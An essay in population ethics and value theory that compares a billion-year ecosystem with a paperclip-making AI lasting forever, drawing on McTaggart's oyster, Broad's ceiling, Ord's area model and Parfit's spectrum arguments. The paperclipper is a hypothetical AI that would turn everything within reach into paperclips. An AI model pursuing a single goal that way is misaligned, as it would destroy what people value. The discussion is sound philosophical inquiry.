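# Whether a permanent outcome of low quality is better than a finite one of high quality

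## The thought experiment and its four outcomes

Suppose one possible future contains a thriving ecosystem that lives for a billion years and then dies out. Another contains only a machine that keeps a mass of paperclips in existence forever. Which future is better is a question in value theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with what makes one state of the world better than another. A year of the ecosystem seems worth more than a year of the paperclips, but the paperclips last forever. The difficulty is deciding whether the extra time can make up for the lower value of each year.

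A paperclipper, a standard example in writing about artificial intelligence, is an imagined AI whose only final goal is that paperclips exist. Everything else matters to it only as a means to that end. The example uses paperclips because hardly anyone has strong feelings about them. *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference page by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky last updated in October 2025, gives a more exact definition, in which the machine scores a future by the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Ten paperclips that last a year count as much as one that lasts ten years, so the scoring includes a rule for trading duration against number. A person judging the same future need not adopt that rule, and much of the disagreement is over whether to adopt something like it.

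### Where the example comes from

The comparison comes from *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. A user called DataPacRat opened the thread with a simpler choice that doesn't involve time. Either all life and intelligence in the solar system (and presumably the universe) dies except for one paperclipper, or the paperclipper dies too. DataPacRat asked whether any intelligence, even a paperclipper's, is worth at least slightly more than none.

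People who answered yes were then asked whether they would prefer the paperclipper to a single bacterium, then to a self-sustaining population of trilobites (sea animals with jointed shells that died out some 250 million years ago) and the ecology that supported them, and then to a population of australopithecines, early relatives of human beings. The series was to continue until they reached something they valued exactly as much as the paperclipper.

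Commenters disagreed: some thought a paperclipper was worse than nothing, and some saw no difference. One would probably take the paperclipper over the trilobites, but without much confidence. Another put the switching point between the trilobites and the australopithecines, closer to the australopithecines, and saw the paperclipper as a memorial to humanity that might survive until the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. At least one person was therefore considering time before anybody asked about it.

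Another commenter, unnamed in the thread, asked over what likely duration the paperclipper is better than the alternative. They split the trilobite case into four outcomes.

| | One billion years | Forever |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem | Finite ecosystem: trilobites live until their sun engulfs the solar system and everything dies | Permanent ecosystem: trilobites live on a self-sustaining planet without end |
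| Paperclipper | Finite paperclipper: the AI runs until the sun engulfs the solar system and the paperclips melt | Permanent paperclipper: the AI keeps a planet-sized mass of paperclips as paperclips without end |

The commenter then supposed that someone might rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as permanent ecosystem, permanent paperclipper, finite ecosystem, finite paperclipper. They gave no argument for this ranking.

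Most of this ranking follows from three modest assumptions: a year of the ecosystem is better than a year of the paperclipper, a year of either is better than nothing, and more good years are better than fewer. Given these, the permanent ecosystem must rank first and the finite paperclipper last, so the dispute about permanence and quality is only about the order of the other two. Someone who puts the permanent paperclipper above the finite ecosystem ranks by duration first and uses quality to break ties, while someone who reverses them ranks by quality first.

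The modest assumptions can be doubted, as the replies to DataPacRat already showed. Anyone who thinks a paperclipper is worse than nothing will rank the permanent paperclipper last, because it would be a bad thing that never ends. An ecosystem will not rank first for anyone who prefers paperclippers to trilobites.

The commenter then dropped the assumption that each outcome's duration is guaranteed. Given their ranking, they thought they might choose the paperclipper over the trilobites if it had a 99.99% chance of lasting forever and the trilobite planet had a 0.01% chance. Both figures are illustrative, and the commenter offered no evidence for them. Each is the chance that a system, once chosen, turns out to be permanent, so the two need not add up to 100%, although here they do. The commenter didn't say what happens if a system fails to last forever, but presumably it lasts a billion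 years instead.

They then offered a different version of the problem, in which the two systems are equally resilient, meaning equally able to withstand the shocks that could end them. The paperclipper then no longer has a better chance of permanence. Unequal odds are closer to a real choice between two systems, but equal resilience is the better assumption for finding out what quality alone contributes.

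The commenter had no settled answer. They noticed that their examples made letting the paperclipper exist seem more acceptable, and took this as a sign that they leaned somewhat towards the paperclipper, though they had not yet quantified how much. Nobody in the thread defended the ranking as a considered view, so it is best treated as an idea to test.

### The terms

That short reply involves several distinct ideas, and arguments about it easily go wrong when two of those ideas share a name.

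Quality is the value an outcome contains per unit of time. For most people, an hour at dinner with friends has higher quality than an hour in a dentist's waiting room. The quality of the ecosystem is q_e, and that of the paperclipper is q_p. A superbly engineered paperclipper might still have low quality in this sense, if little of value exists while it runs.

Each of the four outcomes lasts either a billion years or forever. "Permanent" means strictly without end, so a paperclip outcome that lasted a trillion trillion years would still be finite. This matters because some arguments hold for endless time but fail for every finite duration, however long.

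Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, chosen so that the differences between the numbers have meaning. If someone gives a concert 10, a film 6 and an evening at home 5, the numbers rank the three options and also show that choosing the concert over the film improves the evening four times as much as choosing the film over staying home. A ranking alone doesn't show how large the differences are, so the commenter's ranking would be the same whether the permanent paperclipper was slightly or enormously better than the finite ecosystem.

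The margin starts to matter once the outcome is uncertain. Expected value is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket that has a 1% chance of paying $50, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of 50 cents. We can score the choice of a system that may or may not last in the same way, using utilities instead of dollars.

Two further terms describe ways the distant future can count for less. The discount rate, written δ, is the yearly rate at which value counts for less because it comes later. Someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $105 in a year has a discount rate of 5% a year. The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per year that an outcome ends, given that it has lasted so far, so a highly resilient outcome has a low hazard rate. If one in ten of the light bulbs working at the start of a year fails by the end of it, the bulbs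 have a hazard rate of 10% a year.

Discounting differs from a hazard because it reduces the value of a future year even if that year is certain to arrive, while a hazard makes the year less likely to arrive. Someone who thinks a trilobite's life is worth the same whenever it happens can reject all discounting and still give little weight to trilobites in the far future, because there will probably be none.

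The survival chance is the probability that an outcome is permanent, written p_e for the ecosystem and p_p for the paperclipper. The commenter's 99.99% and 0.01% are survival chances, not yearly figures. A machine with a constant hazard rate of 0.01% a year has a 99.99% chance of surviving any single year, but only about a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years and practically no chance of surviving a billion. A survival chance of 99.99% covers all future years, so it is a much stronger assumption about the machine.

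### What the example holds fixed

The comparison is useful only if quality and duration are the things that vary, so it keeps four other matters constant.

The thought experiment keeps the two systems about the same size. The trilobites have a planet, and the permanent paperclipper maintains a planet-sized mass of paperclips without adding to it. The usual paperclipper, as Yudkowsky defines it, always values more paperclips and would turn everything within reach into them if it could. If the machine in the thought experiment could grow, its future would differ from the ecosystem's in scale as well as length, and nobody could tell which difference was driving their judgement.

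Quality is also constant. The trilobites in year 900 million are worth as much as those in year one, and the same goes for the paperclips. This is the least realistic of the four stipulations, and participants in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* repeatedly departed from it. One remarked that people usually value life for its diversity and for the possibility that it will evolve into something like persons. Another imagined a paperclipper whose parts slowly drift from their original goal until it becomes something more interesting. Both may be right about how such systems would behave, but a person who prefers the trilobites because of what might descend from them is valuing the descendants, and so is answering a different question.

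The choice happens once, and nobody can revise it or bargain over it. It also has no history, unlike another scenario from the commenter who introduced duration. In that scenario, a supernova is about to destroy the solar system, and humanity can save only one person, by uploading his mind to a space probe. He loves making paperclips and will reliably turn into a paperclipper. The person choosing has a virus that would secretly destroy the probe. The commenter pointed out that this paperclipper has some public support (polls run 51 to 49 in its favor) and will survive unless somebody acts. The four outcomes omit such facts because, although they may well affect what the person with the virus ought to do, they have no obvious bearing on how good a future full of paperclips is.

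Finally, no humans survive in any of the four outcomes, so nobody can enjoy the trilobites or repair the machine. One participant in the thread objected that the outcomes therefore have no utility, because the dead have no preferences to satisfy. Someone replied that the person choosing now makes the judgement, and can prefer one future to another without living to see either. The participant still said they would flip a coin. Comparing the four outcomes requires accepting that a future can be better or worse with no people in it.

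It also helps to assume that the rest of the universe is lifeless and will stay that way. Several commenters chose the empty future over the paperclipper because they expected the machine to prevent life from arising again. DataPacRat admitted wanting to ask about a sterile universe from the start, but hedging because of doubts about how sterile the real one is.

### Three separate questions

The commenter mixes together three questions in the remark about the odds, and it is possible to be right about one and wrong about another.

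Whether the permanent paperclipper is better than the finite ecosystem is a question about value. The example fixes how long each system lasts, so no discovery about stars or machines can settle the question, and two people who agree on every fact may still give different answers.

How likely each system is to last depends on facts such as what happens to planets as their suns age and whether a machine can go on repairing itself. Someone with no opinion on the worth of paperclips could investigate these facts.

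A ranking and a pair of probabilities are not enough to decide, because the ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose two people accept both the commenter's ranking and the probabilities of 99.99% and 0.01%. The first thinks the permanent ecosystem is only a little better than the permanent paperclipper, and would probably take the nearly certain paperclips. The second thinks it is vastly better, and might reasonably hold out for the 0.01% chance.

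## The view that enough time outweighs higher quality

The most direct argument for ranking the permanent paperclipper above the finite ecosystem comes from summation, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of its value at each time, with no upper limit. If a year of paperclips has any positive value, then enough of those years are worth more than a billion years of trilobites, and a machine that runs forever will eventually run for that many years.

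### McTaggart's oyster

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart made this argument about lives in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence*. He died before he could publish the volume, so the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad published it in 1927, following instructions McTaggart had left (Broad 1927, *Editor's Preface*).

McTaggart compared a million years of excellent human life with the life of something like an oyster. In phrases that Kraut (2017) quotes in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, the oyster-like creature has "very little consciousness" and "a very little excess of pleasure over pain". McTaggart's thesis is that the creature's life will be better than the human one if it goes on long enough. If it goes on longer still, it will be a million times better. (Kraut rejects the thesis, because he thinks that enough of the best human goods is better than any amount of an oyster's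 pleasure.)

McTaggart conceded that many people would choose the million years, followed by annihilation, over an oyster-like life of any length, but he thought they would be making a mistake. In the same passage he accepted a parallel conclusion about population, that a universe of very many people whose lives are barely worth living might be better than one with far fewer people whose lives are superb. The philosopher Derek Parfit later made this famous as the repugnant conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* cites McTaggart among the earlier writers who noticed it. McTaggart saw no reason to trust the feeling of repugnance, according to the same encyclopedia's *John M. E. McTaggart*.

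The oyster McTaggart describes does at least feel something. McTaggart (1908) held in *The Individualism of Value* that only conscious beings and their states are good for their own sake. On that view, a paperclipper with no experiences would have a q_p of zero, and no length of time would make up for that. Whether q_p is above zero is a separate question, and we will assume for now that it is.

### The argument in steps

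For the four outcomes, McTaggart's reasoning needs four premises:

1. Every year of the permanent outcome has some positive value, which never falls below a fixed minimum.
2. The date of a year makes no difference to its value.
3. The value of the whole outcome is the sum of the values of its years.
4. That sum has no upper limit.

It follows that a permanent outcome is better than any outcome of finite length and finite quality. The other premises already imply that the total has no upper limit, but this is worth stating separately because someone can find it natural to add years together and still balk at a total that grows without end.

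The argument also requires each year's value to stay above a fixed minimum. Suppose the first year of paperclips is worth 1 unit, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Every year has some value, but the total never exceeds 2. The thought experiment avoids this problem by keeping quality constant.

Now suppose that q_p is 1% of q_e. Call a year of the ecosystem 100 units and a year of the paperclipper 1 unit. The finite ecosystem is worth 100 × 1 billion, or 100 billion units. The paperclipper accumulates one unit a year, so it matches the ecosystem after 100 billion years, and after 200 billion years it is worth twice as much. In general, the paperclipper draws level after

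T = (q_e / q_p) × 1 billion years.

If q_p were only a millionth of q_e, the paperclipper would need a quadrillion years to catch up, and at a billionth it would need a quintillion. A larger gap in quality delays that point but doesn't prevent it, because the machine never stops.

The first 200 billion years of the permanent paperclipper are already worth more than the finite ecosystem, and every later year adds to that value, so this calculation doesn't require an infinite total. Infinite totals cause trouble when both outcomes are permanent, but here the ecosystem ends.

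The result depends heavily on whether q_p is above zero. If a year of paperclips is worth a billionth of a year of trilobites, the permanent paperclipper is better than the finite ecosystem. If it is worth nothing, the paperclipper never catches up, and if it is slightly bad, the outcome gets worse forever. Two people who both regard paperclips as almost worthless can therefore rank the two outcomes in opposite orders. This is an uncomfortable feature of summation, because a tiny positive value is hard to tell from none. One participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* was tempted to choose the empty future for a similar reason. They expected that if they granted any value to one paperclipper, somebody would use it to "prove" that they valued enough paperclippers above a small number of humans.

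The years seem to add up because each is exactly like the one before. After the machine has run for 100 billion years, it is hard to see why one more year should add less to the whole than the earlier ones did. A person might get bored, and a second dessert is usually less enjoyable than the first, but boredom and fullness lower the quality of the later experience, which the example holds constant. Someone who thinks the extra year adds less has to explain why its value should depend on how many similar years came before.

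People who hold rival views reject different premises. Anyone who thinks paperclips are worthless denies that the machine's years have positive value. Anyone who applies a discount rate rejects the premise that dates make no difference to value. Defenders of quality superiority must deny either that the value of a lower good rises without limit or that ordinary numbers on a single scale measure both trilobites and paperclips, because enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number. People who think a history can be worth more than its separate years deny that its value is the sum of the values of those years.

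### Broad's doubts about adding years

Broad (1938), in *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy*, accepted part of this reasoning and doubted the rest. McTaggart took as self-evident the principle that, other things being equal, the value of a state varies with how long it lasts. He inferred that a weaker good can surpass a stronger one by lasting longer. Broad pointed out that this does not follow, because the principle covers cases where only duration varies, while the conclusion is about cases where duration and intensity both vary. For the same reason, the modest assumptions about the four outcomes do not settle how the permanent paperclipper ranks against the finite ecosystem.

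Nor did Broad find it self-evident that twice the duration means twice the value. Perhaps each extra year adds something, but less than the year before, so that the total approaches a limit. One of his formulas with this property is

v = V × t / (t + b)

where t is how long the state has lasted, V is the limit, and b is the time it takes to get halfway there. Suppose b is a billion years for both systems, and the limit is 100 for the ecosystem and 1 for the paperclipper. After a billion years the ecosystem is worth 50. The paperclipper never quite reaches 1, so it never catches up. The two systems start out accumulating value at a ratio of 100 to 1, as before, and the ceiling alone reverses the answer.

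But a ceiling also means that the permanent ecosystem can be worth no more than 100, only twice as much as the ecosystem that dies out after a billion years. Nearly all of its endless future adds almost no value. If badness has a ceiling too, the later ages of endless misery hardly matter either. Someone who likes how a ceiling limits the paperclipper's value may not want to accept this.

Broad also made a concession that fits badly with a limit on value. Suppose two states contain exactly the same kinds of good, each at a constant intensity, but one has less of each. Broad thought it had good claims to be self-evident that the weaker state would surpass the stronger one if it lasted long enough. But that is false if the weaker state's limit is below the value the stronger state has already reached, as in the example above. To keep both ideas, he would have had to say that a weaker good approaches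 the same limit as a stronger one, but more slowly.

McTaggart thought that every good except love eventually adds less and less value as it intensifies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the value of those other goods as approaching, but never passing, that of a certain amount of love. If that limit applied to whole lives, an oyster's pleasure could never outweigh a human life with enough love in it, and the oyster argument would contradict McTaggart's own theory. Broad took the limit to apply to how much value a good can produce in a finite time. On his reading, the oyster keeps accumulating value at its low rate for as long as it lives, so the argument is consistent with the theory.

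Broad's main objection to preferring the oyster's life was that it differs in kind from a human life. A human life has a pattern over time and contains reasoning and self-knowledge, which an oyster's presumably lacks altogether. He compared the human life to an opera and the oyster's to a single note on a tin whistle. He therefore doubted that it would be a mistake to prefer even fifty years of brilliant life to a billion years as a moderately happy oyster. He made both lives end to avoid comparing something finite with something infinite. If a life's value is the sum of the values of its years, that preference is correct only if a year of the brilliant life is worth more than 20 million oyster years.

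This is also relevant to the paperclipper, since paperclips differ from trilobites in kind and not just in degree. It is less clear how much the ecosystem gains from its pattern over time, because its quality stays level for a billion years, whereas an opera develops. Broad's argument would give more support to an ecosystem that develops, but the thought experiment doesn't include development.

### Value as an area

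A recent model makes summation easy to draw. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, represents a possible future as a curve on a graph, with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment up the side. The total value is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v(t) is the value at time t, τ (tau) is how long the future lasts, and v̄ is the average value over that time. The integral adds up the value at every moment, and multiplying the average by the duration gives the same total.

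Ord built the model to compare ways of influencing humanity's future, but the mathematics isn't specific to humans, and he allows the height of the curve to include things other than wellbeing, such as art or the environment. The finite ecosystem becomes a rectangle 100 units high and a billion years wide. The paperclipper's rectangle is only 1 unit high, so it reaches the same area after 100 billion years. An ecosystem with an uneven history would not be a rectangle, but its total would be the same if its height averaged 100 units, for example if it spent half of its billion years at 150 units and half at 50.

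Ord assumes the trade between quality and duration in setting up his model, although the graph can make it look like a result of geometry. He assumes that value is at least roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up. He also assumes that value is separable across time, meaning that each contribution belongs to a particular date and the total is the sum of the contributions. Finally, he gives earlier value no preference over later value. He concludes from these assumptions that a future a thousand times as long is a thousand times better if other things are equal.

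He acknowledges that the model can't represent the view that futures are better when the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives is higher, or the view that additional people add less value the more people there are over all time. It also can't represent Broad's ceiling on the value of a lasting state. Someone who accepts such a ceiling can agree about the area of each rectangle but deny that area measures value. The model covers only futures of finite length, so the permanent paperclipper can't be graphed, but a rectangle 200 billion years wide is enough to exceed the finite ecosystem's area.

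Broad wrote down a similar integral in 1938, with a second term that subtracts bad things, and found it less plausible the more explicitly he stated it. It seemed to imply that value is a substance that builds up in a thing over time, like electric charge. He couldn't see how an experience could contain such a store of value.

This objection seems weaker than his others. The distance someone has walked is a fact about the walk, even though it isn't stored in the walker. McTaggart had made a comparable point about adding value across conscious beings. A town can't get drunk, but one town can be more drunken than another if we mean the total drunkenness of its inhabitants. The total value of a future could be the same kind of aggregate, taken over years instead of people. That would still leave open whether the future with the larger total is better.

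### Whether intuition fails with very large numbers

Many people will still feel sure that the oyster's life isn't the better one. McTaggart attributed this to two mistakes. We can easily picture how a brilliant life differs from a dull one, but not how one enormous length of time differs from a far longer one. We also give too little weight to the very remote future, so annihilation a million years away hardly seems to count against the brilliant life.

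Broad agreed that both mistakes are real. But in his own version of the choice, the brilliant life ends after only fifty years, and he still doubted that choosing it would be a mistake. People may neglect the oyster's distant pleasures, but they can't be choosing the shorter life because its end seems too far away to matter.

The difficulty of picturing long periods remains a good explanation. Someone who compares 100 billion years of paperclips with 200 billion will probably feel no difference. If a feeling doesn't change when the duration doubles, it is poor evidence about how much duration matters.

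However, this applies to both sides. "Forever" is no easier to picture than a quintillion years, so a feeling that the permanent paperclipper must be better because it never ends is just as suspect. A person may also reject the oyster's life without trying to picture its length, because they know what a bland pleasure is like and think that no amount of repetition would make it very valuable.

Calculation can correct our intuitions about numbers when we agree on how the quantity accumulates. Someone who underestimates what a small deposit will be worth after a century of compound interest will accept the right figure once they see the arithmetic. McTaggart and his critics disagree about how value accumulates, so arithmetic can't settle their dispute. The defence weakens one objection to summation, but the case for adding years without limit still has to rest on the argument's premises.

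### Permanence as a good in itself

A person can prefer the permanent paperclipper for reasons that don't depend on adding up the value of each year. One participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, for example, saw the machine as a memorial to humanity.

Two changes to the example show how summation differs from valuing permanence for its own sake. If paperclips have no value from year to year, so that q_p is zero, an endless supply of them is worth nothing under summation, but someone who values permanence can still want the machine to exist. If instead q_p is 1% of q_e and the paperclipper stops after a trillion years, its total value is ten times that of the finite ecosystem, so a believer in summation will prefer it. Someone who values permanence has no special reason to prefer it, because it ends.

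The memorial is a mixed case because it would end with the heat death of the universe, and part of its appeal was that paperclips are a human invention. The participant also wondered whether the preference came from confusion, since it was an aesthetic choice about a universe they would never observe.

Another exchange in the thread suggests that an unseen memorial may be worth little. Someone described two lifeless planets that look the same from outside, one of which has replicas of every museum and library on Earth hidden inside, where nobody will ever find them. A participant replied that they would pick that planet if the choice were free, but not if it cost them five dollars. This is one person's answer, but anyone who shares it will find it hard to place much value on a mass of paperclips as a monument.

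A closely related view is that things that end matter less, or not at all. One participant considered the two original futures equivalent because the universe would end up in the same state either way. By that reasoning, the finite ecosystem is no better than a planet on which nothing ever lived, since a billion years of trilobites would not change the final state. Someone replied that what happens along the way matters as well as how things end.

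The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a more developed reply in his 1971 essay *The Absurd*. He argued that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. The eventual extinction of the trilobites would therefore not be a reason to think less of the years they had. Nagel also doubted that lasting longer would help. If a life is absurd when it lasts seventy years, he asked, wouldn't it be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever?

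Nagel's argument is a bigger problem for people who value permanence in itself than for people who add up value over time. The second group can agree that a year of trilobites is worth just as much whether or not they die out, and still prefer the permanent paperclipper because it lasts so many more years. People who prefer it only because it never ends still have to explain why it is good for something pointless to go on forever.

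## The view that no length of time makes up for lost quality

Derek Parfit, who named the repugnant conclusion, took the opposite view to McTaggart about single lives. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004, first published in 1986), he compared two futures he might have. In the Century of Ecstasy, he lives for another 100 years, all of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he lives forever, but his life is always barely worth living. Nothing bad happens in it, and the only good things are potatoes and muzak, the bland recorded music played in shops.

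The choice has the same structure as the one between the finite ecosystem and the permanent paperclipper. Parfit preferred the Century, believed it would be the better future for him, and expected many people to agree. He knew that if the value of each day simply adds up, the Eternity must eventually be worth more. He replied that this reasoning puts all pleasures on a single scale of value, and he denied that such a scale exists. In his view, each drab day is worth having, but no amount of that value could be as good for him as the Century.

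Parfit compared his claim to John Stuart Mill's view that human pleasures differ in quality from a pig's. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had objected that any comparison of quality must really be a comparison of quantity, which would be true if there were only one scale.

This view, called quality superiority, holds that enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. The word "enough" makes it more moderate than it may sound, since Parfit didn't have to say that one second of ecstasy is better than the whole Drab Eternity. Cardinal Newman, whom Parfit cites, went further and held that even the smallest sin is worse than any amount of pain.

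His reply explains how the preference for the Century could be correct, but the main evidence that it is correct is the preference itself. That evidence is a little unreliable, because people who imagine an eternity of muzak probably imagine being bored, although Parfit stipulated that the life contains nothing bad.

BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces a thought experiment from the philosopher Roger Crisp's 1997 book on Mill. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you either the composer Joseph Haydn's life or an oyster's. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath, but presumably won't get bored. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as you like.

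The angel's offer doesn't have to involve an endless life. Someone who turns down every finite length can't be objecting only to infinity. However, Haydn's influence on the symphony also benefited other people, so a soul might choose his life partly for their sake. Parfit's version has less of this problem.

### Kraut's four diagnoses

If McTaggart was wrong about the oyster, some step in his reasoning must be at fault. Kraut considers four possibilities, all about a single creature's life, and they don't work equally well when applied to a whole world.

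One is that the oyster's pleasures never add up to a larger good for the oyster. It may want to eat now, but it has no desire to eat tomorrow and no idea of itself as something that lasts, so it can't combine its pleasures or care about their total. This doesn't carry over to worlds, because the person comparing two worlds does the adding, so nobody inside them has to. If it did, it would count against the ecosystem, since trilobites presumably thought no more about the future than oysters do. In the four outcomes, only the paperclipper has a goal that covers the distant future.

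Or perhaps there is a limit to how long a pleasure stays good for the oyster, so that after some days or years it feels the same pleasure but no longer benefits. A limit within one life is little evidence of a limit for an ecosystem, where new animals keep replacing old ones. A trilobite that hatches in year 900 million has had no earlier pleasures to count toward the limit. The limit applies more naturally to the paperclips, since the same ones could exist throughout.

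A milder version of this view holds that the pleasures add less and less value over time, so their total value approaches a limit without reaching it. Broad's formula for the value of a lasting state works this way. This version can apply to a world as easily as to a life.

Kraut favors the remaining diagnosis, that goods belong to different orders. He compares the oyster to a student who writes many C papers, which doesn't make her a better student than one who writes fewer A papers. The same reasoning applies to worlds if the ecosystem contains a good of a higher order than any the paperclips have. Kraut thinks we don't need to explain why no amount of mild pleasure could be enough. He says we know from experience what a mildly pleasant taste and the best parts of human life are like, and can judge that enough of the best parts is better than any amount of the taste.

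I find this hard to treat as decisive, since McTaggart also thought his own principle self-evident.

The comparison with students also depends on our habit of judging them by the quality of their work rather than the amount. The dispute is over whether to judge worlds the same way.

### A ceiling on total value

The idea that later years add less is easy to turn into numbers. Suppose the value an outcome produces at age t counts with a weight of e^(−t/τ), where τ is 10 billion years. The weight starts at 1, falls to about 0.37 after 10 billion years, and is close to zero after 100 billion. The total value of an outcome that lasts for a time T is then

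V = ∫₀^T q e^(−t/τ) dt = qτ(1 − e^(−T/τ))

As T grows, the total approaches qτ but never passes it. If q_e is 1 per billion years and q_p is 0.01, the four outcomes have the following totals.

| Outcome | Total value |
|---|---|
| Permanent ecosystem | 10 |
| Finite ecosystem | 0.95 |
| Permanent paperclipper | 0.1 |
| Finite paperclipper | 0.0095 |

The finite ecosystem is worth more than nine times as much as the permanent paperclipper, but this depends on τ. If τ is 100 billion years, the permanent paperclipper is worth 1 and the finite ecosystem about 0.995, so the paperclipper is slightly better. It is also better with the original τ if q_p is more than about 9.5% of q_e. A ceiling therefore differs from quality superiority, because under a ceiling a long enough outcome can still make up for a moderate loss of quality.

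A year's weight depends on how long the outcome has already lasted, not on the date, so an ecosystem that began five billion years from now would start with full weight. When both outcomes begin today, the arithmetic is the same as for a discount rate, but here later years count for less because of how much has come before them.

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, considered the view that extra good lives add less and less value, up to a limit. The main difficulty is that extra lives full of suffering don't become less bad as their number grows, and Parfit thought it implausible to limit only the value of good lives.

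Suppose each billion years of the ecosystem also contains 0.05 units of suffering, which always counts in full. The good can never exceed 10 units, but the suffering reaches 10 units after 200 billion years and keeps growing. A permanent ecosystem would then be a disaster, even though every period contains 20 times as much good as suffering. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek describe the same problem for populations, where adding more groups with the same mix of lives can turn a very good population into a very bad one. Limiting the badness as well removes the problem but implies, as Broad's ceiling does, that endless misery hardly gets worse.

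### Parfit's perfectionism

Quality superiority is possible even if every extra year of a lower good adds as much value as the one before, because the total may still never match the value of enough of the higher good. Parfit tried to extend this claim from single lives to whole outcomes, and called the extended view perfectionism. It concerns what he called the best things in life, such as the best creative activity, aesthetic experience and relationships between people. According to perfectionism, a change that destroys one of these makes the outcome worse, even if it greatly benefits the people it affects.

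Parfit reached this idea by imagining two versions of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. In the first, everybody has one of the best experiences once, and the rest of life is muzak and potatoes. In the second, the best things have disappeared. Parfit found it less repugnant to rank the first version above a smaller, flourishing population than to rank the second above it. This suggests that people who recoil from such a world are reacting partly to the loss of the best things, and not only to how little each person has.

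The same view applies to long futures. Beard and Kaczmarek consider a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, after which the survivors' descendants live for millions of years with lives that are barely worth living. On their reading of Parfit's later work, going from peace to this future is a greater loss than going from this future to extinction, because the best things are already gone. Parfit had thought extinction the far greater loss, but he expected civilization to continue among the survivors' descendants and the best things to increase.

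Parfit wrote that perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy". He didn't believe that preserving great art always matters more than preventing agony. He also thought that good things don't fall into separate categories. Newman could treat sin as infinitely worse than pain because the two are so unlike. But the quality of music falls gradually from Mozart to muzak, with Haydn not far below Mozart, even though the two ends may seem as unlike as sin and pain.

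A perfectionist has to object to some step in this series. It would be absurd to refuse great benefits to badly off people just to keep a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro* from being replaced by an even worse one. Parfit thought the objection had to come at the start, when the world loses Mozart. But the people who lose Mozart still have Haydn, so it isn't obvious why that loss should outweigh any benefit, however large.

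### The spectrum argument

The worry about gradual differences leads to a more precise argument against quality superiority. It has two premises:

1. An outcome that has 1% less quality but lasts ten times as long is better.
2. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. (Philosophers call this transitivity.)

The finite ecosystem has a quality of 100 and lasts a billion years. One step gives an outcome with a quality of 99 that lasts 10 billion years, and a second gives a quality of 98.01 for 100 billion years. After n steps, the quality is 100 × 0.99ⁿ and the duration is 10ⁿ billion years. Quality first falls below 1 after 459 steps, when it is about 0.99 and the outcome lasts 10⁴⁶⁸ years.

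The first premise implies that each outcome is better than the one before it. Transitivity then implies that the last outcome is better than the finite ecosystem, even though it has less than 1% of the ecosystem's quality. A permanent paperclipper of the same quality as the last outcome would be even better, because it would last longer.

The argument doesn't depend on summation, under which each step multiplies total value by 9.9. The first premise requires only that each step be some improvement, and someone who doubts that years simply add up may still think that ten times as long at 99% of the quality is a good trade. Parfit applies the argument to the possible lives of one person. Each life is much longer but slightly worse than the one before, and the last is enormously long but contains only the pleasures of a baby who never develops. He believed we should reject the conclusion that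 this last life is better than the first.

There is also an argument for the first premise itself, which Parfit presents in terms of populations but which works for periods of time too. Compare three futures:

- a billion years at level 100
- a billion years at level 101, followed by a million billion years at level 95
- the same total length as the second future, all at level 99

The second future seems better than the first, because its first billion years are better and the rest are still very good. The third seems better than the second, because it gives up a little quality early on for four more levels over a vastly longer period. If both judgements are right, a 1% cut in quality is worth accepting for a long enough future. Repeating the argument again leads to lower and lower quality, and anyone who wants to avoid that has to reject one of the two judgements, both of which are hard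 to reject.

### Where the argument might fail

The simplest reply is to reject one of the steps in the series. If values are precise, quality superiority implies that at some step a tenfold increase in duration fails to make up for losing 1% of quality. It is difficult to say which step, because the outcomes on either side of any step are so close in quality that it is hard to believe only one of them contains a higher good.

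A ceiling avoids this sharp line because it makes nearly every step a change for the worse. With τ at 10 billion years, the first two steps are improvements, but the third is not, because extending the outcome from 100 billion years to a trillion adds too little value to offset the 1% loss of quality. Each later step loses about 1% of the total value, and the outcome becomes worse than the finite ecosystem at step 235. This view is consistent, but it means repeatedly turning down a future ten times as long to avoid a 1% loss of quality.

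Other philosophers deny transitivity. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have used arguments of this kind to cast doubt on it. Huemer (2010) reports in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that Rachels held that a moment of ecstasy is better than any duration of muzak-and-potatoes pleasure. If transitivity fails, every step can be an improvement while the last outcome is still worse than the first. One explanation is that duration determines which of two outcomes is better when they are nearly equal in quality, but quality determines it when they are far apart.

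Many people react to the series this way, but these judgements make choosing very difficult, because each of the 460 outcomes would be worse than some other. A person who acted on them could pay a small amount for each improvement, then pay again to swap the last outcome for the first, and end up where they started with less money.

In his late reply, Parfit accepts that "better than" is transitive but denies that all comparisons are precise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, which might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet the first is clearly worse than the last. When two things are very different in kind, neither may be better, and a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. Parfit calls such things imprecisely equally good.

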